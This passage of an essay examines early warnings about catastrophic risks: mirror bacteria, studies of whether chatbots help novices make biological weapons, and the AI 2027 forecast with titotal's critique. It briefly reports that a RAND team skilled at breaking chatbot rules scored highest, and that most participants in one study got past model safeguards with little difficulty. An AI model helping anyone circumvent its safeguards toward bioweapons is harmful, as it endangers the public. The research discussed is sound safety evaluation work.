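The most prominent published critique came from Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose research the limits might affect. Zhu makes mirror proteins and has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) wrote that mirror organisms lie "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, whereas a cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

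Zhu knows these difficulties first-hand, but they are mainly a reason not to act quickly. Adamala and colleagues also said that mirror life was at least a decade away. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of them helped to found, has since spoken of 10 to 30 years. If Zhu is right, there is more time to decide, but a mirror bacterium would be no safer once someone made one.

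The immune system objection concerns how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Zhu cites a letter by R. Derda and others about glycans, complex sugars that would be part of any mirror bacterium. Natural glycans are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the immune system may recognise a whole mirror bacterium better than tests on isolated mirror proteins suggest. Imperiale and Casadevall add that some ordinary bacteria carry mirror-form amino acids in their outer coats, which can provoke antibodies. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but they expect part of the normal antibody response to fail because the body cannot cut up mirror proteins in the usual way. They doubt that the rest of the response would be enough to rely on.

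Other critics questioned whether mirror bacteria would survive outdoors. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia in Japan. At one, Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, argued that a mirror bacterium would benefit from having few predators but would have less to eat. It also could not swap genes with natural organisms, so it would adapt slowly. If it could not make an essential nutrient, it would probably die out before evolving the ability to do so. He suggested that the global threat was relatively low.

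Furusawa's argument applies best to a weak strain that escapes by accident. Adamala and colleagues also worried that someone might deliberately make a hardier one, which they thought would be comparatively easy once any mirror bacterium existed. A theoretical physicist at the other Japanese meeting guessed that a single escaped organism had almost no chance of surviving, but a laboratory accident could release far more than one.

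Esvelt says nobody has taken "a meaningful swing" at the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything. This seems too dismissive of the objections about glycans and food, which don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe but make some steps in the threat model less certain. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He also thinks there are too many unknowns for a proper risk assessment, and it is hard to see how he can be confident of both.

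### Conferences and official positions

Institutions have mostly sided with the warning, at least on creating whole organisms. Participants at a June 2025 conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris concluded that nobody should create mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias, though its advice does not bind UNESCO's member states. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks in March 2026. Funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have said they will not pay for work that leads to a mirror microbe.

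These endorsements are less independent than they look. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but much of the document closely follows the *Science* article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which gets some of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has arranged many of the discussions. A 2025 review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety deserves more weight, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as independent and says that it supported the main findings.

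The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the fund's request, and not all the participants agreed with the fund. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists individual speakers' points without endorsing them. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. Several wanted experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

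The strongest disagreement came at a meeting in Tokyo in September 2025, where the Japanese Society for Cell Synthesis Research discussed the subject for an afternoon. Most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells that scientists could control, such as fragile artificial ones, as long as laboratories contained them strictly. Many participants work on artificial cells, and most of the researchers resisted a ban that might cover their own projects. Some also warned that rules on new technology are hard to remove later, as Karnofsky did about AI laws. Adamala and colleagues had already rejected relying on controllable cells, because safeguards can fail and other people could remove them.

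### How early to stop

The original authors have not withdrawn their main claim, but the argument about which earlier research to limit has changed. The 2024 article did not single out the ribosome. Adamala and others now see a mirror ribosome as the natural place to stop, in her case because she thinks the path from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Even Ellington said at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Zhu replies that a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery and is still far from a living organism.

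Two other signers of the warning, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, wrote *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) with three co-authors. It proposes that, instead of an outright ban, researchers stop at a series of decision points to weigh the evidence before going further. A reply in the same magazine, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objected that this procedure suits legitimate researchers but takes too little account of people who want to cause a catastrophe.

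Zhu would put the main checkpoint at the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He thinks governments would still have time to write rules after that, because a mirror version would be much harder to build. He compares early restrictions to banning gene cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin. But biologists did pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and bacteria were still making insulin within a few years, which weakens the comparison.

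Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) disagree with Zhu in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue there are few reliable early warning signs, and that the first success might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Who is right depends largely on how long it would take to get from Zhu's checkpoint to a mirror cell. Many researchers at the Tokyo meeting expected the ordinary cell within a decade. One leading scientist there thought even a century might be too short for a mirror cell, while the fund's estimate for mirror life starts at ten years.

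### Naming, evidencing and enabling

The fifth condition for useful early disclosure is that publishing adds less risk than criticism removes. Applying this condition requires distinguishing between naming a risk, giving evidence for it and giving someone the means to cause the harm.

The board never wanted to hide the risk that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and its redacted papers would have announced it. The evidence for this risk came from ferret experiments. To check them properly, another laboratory would need to know what the researchers had changed and how, and a malicious reader would want the same information. Because the evidence was hard to separate from the means of causing harm, redaction looked attractive but would have greatly hindered criticism.

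For instance, the six dissenting members argued that changes selected in a laboratory might have little to do with how wild viruses evolve, which was a reason to doubt that the details were useful. But the obvious way to test this argument is for many flu researchers to compare those changes with samples from birds and people, which they can do only if they know what the changes are. If the details had been redacted, the board's critics and supporters would both have had to take the answer on trust.

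The majority may still have been wrong. If publishing the details added even a small chance of a deliberate pandemic, that risk might have outweighed the benefit of better criticism. The absence of an attack since 2012 doesn't settle the matter, just as a collider's first safe decade is little evidence about a small yearly risk.

The evidence about mirror bacteria was much safer to publish. It came largely from ordinary immunology and ecology, so a sugar chemist could challenge it without learning how to build anything. The idea had been in print since 1992, and governments were already funding work towards mirror cells. Withholding the evidence would have hidden little from a determined attacker, and well-meaning scientists would have carried on working towards mirror cells. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the warning's signers do not believe anybody is now trying to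 make a mirror bacterium. If they are right, the warning has already removed some risk. However, Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed an important tool for artificial cells, told the Tokyo meeting that he had considered mirror life one of the field's goals and that research should proceed if containment can guarantee safety.

The warning still created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it publicised experts' view that a particular organism is a possible threat to all life. Kalra and colleagues say that those who might pursue mirror life include people who believe they could control it as a weapon. They nevertheless reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are available in many countries and secret programmes would make rivals suspicious.

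The technical report was riskier to publish than the short article, because it analyses what prevents anyone from making mirror bacteria and how progress might remove those obstacles. Critics like Zhu need that analysis to argue about feasibility, and it is of little use to an attacker while the remaining work would take a decade and a large budget. It will become more useful to attackers as the technology improves, and nobody can unpublish it. So the report probably met the fifth condition in 2024, but a more detailed report in 2035 might not.

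Researchers can narrow the disagreement a good deal without making anything dangerous. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules. Work on detection has also begun, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposed one method in October 2026. But some participants in Tokyo wanted experiments on how a dangerous thing interacts with living organisms, and testing survival in soil or the sea that way would eventually require making a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues ask for compelling evidence before anyone makes one. If that evidence could come only from studying the organism itself, critics could weaken the claim but never fully meet that standard.

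## The claim that AI could help make biological weapons

Unlike mirror bacteria, which nobody can study without first making them, chatbots already exist, so researchers can test part of the claim that one would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They can do this by giving people a harmless version of the work. The people who first made the claim in 2023 did not compare chatbots with an ordinary internet search. By 2026 other researchers had run a laboratory trial with 153 novices, half of whom had AI models to help them.

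### The missing comparison

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early test, a one-hour exercise on an MIT course. Students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible germs, outlined how to make them, and suggested ways around a lack of laboratory skill. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic germs widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

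Four months later, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported on a hackathon about the 1918 flu virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download. One version had its usual safeguards, and the researchers had tuned the other to remove them. Participants found some, but not all, of the information they would have needed. The paper nevertheless concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give people enough help to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards were. Kevin Esvelt, whose worries had started the private discussions about mirror bacteria, co-wrote both papers.

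A blogger who writes as 1a3orn then checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn complains that a surprising number of the citations led back to the one-hour exercise at MIT. The post asks two questions of any such evidence:

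- Does the AI model provide anything that people can't easily get from a search engine or a textbook?
- Is a lack of that information what stops people from making weapons?

Neither 2023 paper included a group that used only the internet, so their experiments could not have shown that the chatbots made no difference. Gopal and colleagues had argued that models make information easier to use even when it is available elsewhere. 1a3orn replaced the AI models in their argument with "Google search", and the argument worked equally well against search engines.

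One of the hackathon's authors agreed in the comments that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk. They still expected future models to significantly raise it, since a chatbot can act as a cheap expert tutor. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the policy paper's distinction between current and future models.

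Open critique worked quickly here. Within weeks, a claim that had sounded like an experimental finding was presented as a prediction, and the critic had not needed a laboratory to show that it was one. The paper's own revision was less satisfactory. Critics had complained that the researchers trained the altered model on virology papers. According to 1a3orn, the new version stated that this training had made no real difference, but cited no experiment to support that claim.

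### Two controlled studies

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. RAND used models from summer 2023, so its study probably began before 1a3orn's post. OpenAI cites both 2023 papers in its report and gives the missing comparison as a reason for its own study's design.

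*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9.

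The plans averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack. But twelve teams is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from RAND's figures (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

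The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or AI and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting chatbots to break their rules and scored 5.24, the highest score. However, judging by its chat logs, it seems to have earned its biology score by reading published papers carefully. Its plan also did not go through the graders' final discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

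One of the chatbots in RAND's exercise refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to search engines. The exercise therefore tested the models together with their safeguards, and its results are weaker evidence about a model with its safeguards removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse to answer dangerous questions. In a session of up to five hours, everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a weapon. The experts who marked the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

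GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time. Only the biologists had the unrestricted version, so the study can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of the version they used.

### The argument over statistical significance

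OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Someone who runs 50 independent tests on noise therefore has about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

OpenAI made 50 comparisons, using five measures on five tasks in two groups of people. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 0.1%, and a study with 25 people in each group would miss most real effects at that threshold. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the report that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

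Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistics and underestimated GPT-4's effect. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the main objection to the study was its statistical correction. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it. The study was too small to show whether this fourfold difference was due to GPT-4 or luck.

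OpenAI had a reason to correct for multiple comparisons, since otherwise it could have been accused of picking whichever of the 50 results it liked. But the correction makes missed warnings more likely as it reduces false alarms, and OpenAI itself points out that a missed warning may be far worse when testing whether a model is dangerous. Total accuracy was also an obvious choice of main measure. If OpenAI had committed to it in advance, it would not have needed the correction, and its main result would have been statistically significant on the same data.

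OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", but a forum post made the result sound even more reassuring by summarising the study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. In a small example of public correction, the post's writer later added a note about Marcus's criticism after another user pointed it out.

Even a significant result would not have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning but admitted that nobody knew how much difference extra access to information would make. The threshold did little to reassure Marcus, who pointed out that a real group could work together for much longer and learn by trial and error. He added that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would not show whether GPT-5 was safe.

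### Protections before proof

Anthropic was also running its own uplift trials. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes the company's report on Claude 3, which found a minor gain in accuracy and some time saved when the model had no safeguards, and no change when it had them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable gains in planning how to acquire biological weapons. It adds that earlier uplift studies of this kind had very few participants, such as eight to ten.

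In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company added measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections, but its safety framework required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the dangerous level. Because of improved test results, Anthropic could no longer rule out the risk. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had started preparing earlier; its previous model did not require the new standard, but the company expected that a coming one might.

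Under this rule, inconclusive evidence leads to more protection. If the framework had required proof of danger, a result like OpenAI's in 2024 would have changed nothing. The rule suits a question that takes years to settle, provided the burden of the protections is small enough to justify them even if the alarm turns out to be false. Anthropic limited that burden by keeping its restrictions on the model's answers narrow, although they may still get in the way of some legitimate biologists.

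OpenAI took a similar approach the following month. Fortune (2025) reported that its head of safety systems expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI wrote that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It later put its ChatGPT Agent in the "High capability" class for biology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, this means that OpenAI saw a risk that the product could meaningfully help novices.

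### A laboratory trial with novices

RAND and OpenAI had scored written plans and answers, so none of their participants had to make an experiment work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps people make experiments work. The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to have internet access only, while the other 77 also received the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The five tasks used safe materials and represented the skills needed to make a virus from its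 genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task and had to work out the method themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completion of the three core tasks. They had expected AI to make a large difference, and so had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed:

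| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters were badly wrong about the AI group. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

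The other results suggest some benefit from AI. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55% succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, though excluding the others weakens the random assignment. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

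Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. But it uses much more of the data, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

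The participants' records suggest why the benefit was not larger. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show physical technique. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the group without AI grew more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

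### Bigger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a very different result in the same month, using some of the same models. They gave people with little or no biology experience difficult questions and design problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was roughly three and a half times as high as without it.

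Novices with AI also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small. Just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI.

One test showed no benefit from AI. All participants received the scientific paper that explained the underlying method, and the group with AI scored 53%, slightly below the 58% of the group without it. This suggests that much of AI's value lay in finding and explaining published work, which supports the point behind 1a3orn's first question. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to help.

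About 90% of the participants with access to AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered misuse. However, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence about the protections Anthropic had just introduced.

The two studies are compatible, because it is easier to use a chatbot's advice to answer questions about laboratory work than to do the work. 1a3orn's second question was whether information is the real obstacle. OpenAI had already suspected in 2024 that it was not, after finding that much of the dangerous information could be found with a quick search and that attacks were still rare.

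### What a harmless test can show

Karnofsky says the ideal experiment would have people with no expertise try to make and release an actual weapon, some with an AI model and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use a safe proxy, which can overstate or understate how much the AI helps.

Active Site made the work easier than an attacker would find it by providing an equipped laboratory and supplies, and by letting people attempt the parts separately without joining them into one working process. But it also stopped participants from studying at home, asking anyone for help or continuing after eight weeks. In Karnofsky's example of a tripwire, the attacker has perhaps six months and $50,000, and the model's advice gives them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In Active Site's study, 5% of the paid volunteers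 finished the core tasks in 156 hours, but we can't infer from this how someone determined would do in six months.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A model would look harmless in a trial of this size if it did nothing for most students but turned one trained microbiologist in a thousand into a capable attacker. Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited more than others, but they could check only the cell-growing task, because too few participants succeeded at the others, and all their participants were novices.

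### The evidence in late 2026

Both 2026 studies tested models from mid-2025, which clearly helped novices answer difficult biology questions and probably helped them a little in the laboratory. AI companies have since released several generations of models, and neither study establishes an upper limit on what those can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Another laboratory trial with the same tasks would show whether the benefit is growing, although companies would probably have replaced the tested models before the trial finished.

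The trial allows a rough check on an earlier prediction. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress that AI could not yet reliably supply the knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines. He saw a substantial risk that it would supply all of that knowledge within two to three years unless companies added safeguards. Two years later, novices using unfiltered models still got the wrong materials and rarely finished. That counts somewhat against his timing, but one trial can't refute a claim about risk, and the three years weren't over when the trial ended.

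### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The second of the five conditions for useful early disclosure is that critics have the skill and the evidence to test the claim. For this claim, they have had only part of the evidence. RAND did not name the two chatbots it tested. OpenAI published its scores but withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme because they might help an attacker, so outsiders can recalculate its statistics but can't judge whether the questions covered the hardest parts of making a weapon. This may be why the main public argument was about the Bonferroni correction, which critics could understand without knowing biology.

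Information hazards also weakened the experiment. Everyone who takes part in such a study learns something about biological weapons, and OpenAI limited the study to 100 people partly for that reason. A larger sample might have settled the argument about statistical significance.

Some of the evidence behind the original warnings has never been public. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, said that researchers in the field often know of concrete examples they consider too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that someone who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong. Outsiders can't correct that mistake because they can't see the example.

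1a3orn replied that organisations that use secret evidence to seek new laws should explain what would change their minds, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them. They could do this without publishing anything dangerous. Active Site partly met this standard. Its advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security reviewed the ethical risks and authorised publication. But two of the trial's funders had seats on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models.

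## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

A laboratory trial can test how much today's chatbots help a novice, but nobody can test AI systems that don't exist yet, so forecasters have to extrapolate. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), published on 3 April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming in early 2027. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The AI kills everyone in one of the story's two endings, but not in the other, where governments act differently.

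The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 with five research supplements and its simulation code, and paid people who found mistakes. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote their material to make it more fun to read.

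AI 2027's authors did not themselves think superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median (the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late) when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland also said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he thinks a detailed one is worth having even if it is unlikely.

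### From task length to a date

The supplement on timing predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then checks which tasks the AI models can do. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, turned this into a date as follows:

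1. Start in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR, chose a month and a half.
3. Estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. METR had found a doubling every seven months since 2019 but every three and a half months since 2024, and the forecasters settled on four and a half.
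4. Decide whether that pace will hold. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more.
5. Add about four months to make the AI cheap and fast enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and shorten the rest because AI will speed up AI research.

The program repeated this many times with values drawn from a range around each estimate. The median date with Lifland's numbers was August 2027.

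Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for harder skills such as handling huge programs or working without feedback. This gave Lifland a median of December 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032. They added about a year to that, partly because governments might intervene and companies might have setbacks, as they explain in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. The supplement printed all these dates together, so readers could see how much the result depended on the forecaster.

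### The 45-month limit

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its central criticism concerns the doublings that keep getting shorter. If the first takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take:

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around December 2028, whatever its starting value.

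The supplement's parameters confirm this. The table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, before the adjustments in step 5:

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years (Lifland) | 234 | 45 |

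Starting with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter adds more than 13 years to the forecast with a constant doubling time, but only 8 to 16 months to the forecast in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A Reddit user tried this nanosecond start in the full simulation, and the median moved only to 2035. The simulation drew the first doubling time mostly from between 2.5 and 9 months, so the limit on the total time for all doublings is usually between 25 and 90 months, rather than always 45. But the original version kept the 10% reduction fixed.

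Lifland argues that the 45% chance of shrinking doublings should not apply to an AI that starts at nanoseconds, because the arguments for shrinking doublings are stronger for long tasks. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it does not explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary".

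titotal accepted that a curve can go to infinity and still be a decent approximation for a few years, but wanted evidence for this one. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months. With six different curves and a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, titotal could put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

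In a later comment, titotal noted that on the original curve, AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks that require a thousand years of work to tasks that require ten thousand. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model counted AI's own help with research separately, so it is unclear what would cause the jump.

### Other mistakes and the replies

The supplement argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this made accelerating progress more likely. But titotal pointed out that shorter delays make it less likely. If a company held back an old model for seven months and a new one for one month, their release dates would be six months closer together than the dates they finished training, which makes progress look faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument.

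They also apologised for a graph whose curve had not come from the forecasting code. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the curve, which Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had cited a new model's score as consistent with it. The version on the website also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with twice its real time horizon, and the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last instead of 10%.

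In their preferred method, the forecasters fitted a curve to predict when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. The critic titotal at first accused them of leaving those dates out of the write-up, then found the dates in a table and apologised.

The most consequential mistake was in the part of the code that modelled how AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran this code backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had not had a chance to examine this criticism closely, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

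In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in that formula. If AI now multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5, they had intended the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median date about nine months too early. The intended formula never falls below 1, so it would also have avoided titotal's strange result for 2022. It is unclear whether titotal's criticism led them to the bug, but titotal had criticised the same formula six months before they disclosed it.

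Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500. They still considered their model the "least bad" available, and thought publishing it was better than keeping their reasoning private. They also defended using judgement where they lacked data. One commenter objected that a forecast built on smart people's intuitions is a different kind of evidence from one that extends measured trends, and that readers had reason to think they were getting the second kind.

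Others accepted the substance of titotal's critique but not the standard it applied to the forecast. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the work but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* called the critique phenomenal but defended the use of imperfect models. Neither argument does much to defend the bug or the graph, which were wrong by the forecasters' own standards.

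### How far the corrections moved the forecast

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. These are some of them:

| Change in May 2025 | Task-length method | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Shrinking doublings may begin only at longer tasks | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
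| The 10% figure becomes uncertain | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

Adding uncertainty to the 10% figure made little difference. It mattered much more that the original model had assumed doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely.

AI Futures Project replaced the whole model on 31 December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) still relies on METR's trend but ties it to "effective compute", which combines computing power with software improvements. The new model allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for experiments that need computing power no matter how many AI programmers are available.

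The old task-length method put the superhuman coder in January 2027, using Lifland's median for every input and assuming that each doubling in task length takes less time than the last. The new model put it about five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from accounting for experiments. Updated inputs added the rest, including about seven months because measured time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the change therefore came from rethinking the model rather than from new events, so better criticism could have produced much of it in April.

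The forecasts over that period were:

| Date | Superhuman coder, model with Lifland's numbers | AGI, Lifland's own median | AGI, Kokotajlo's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 or December 2028 | 2031 | 2028 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 or March 2030 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | – | 2033 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | – | 2035 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | 2032 | January 2035 | December 2030 |

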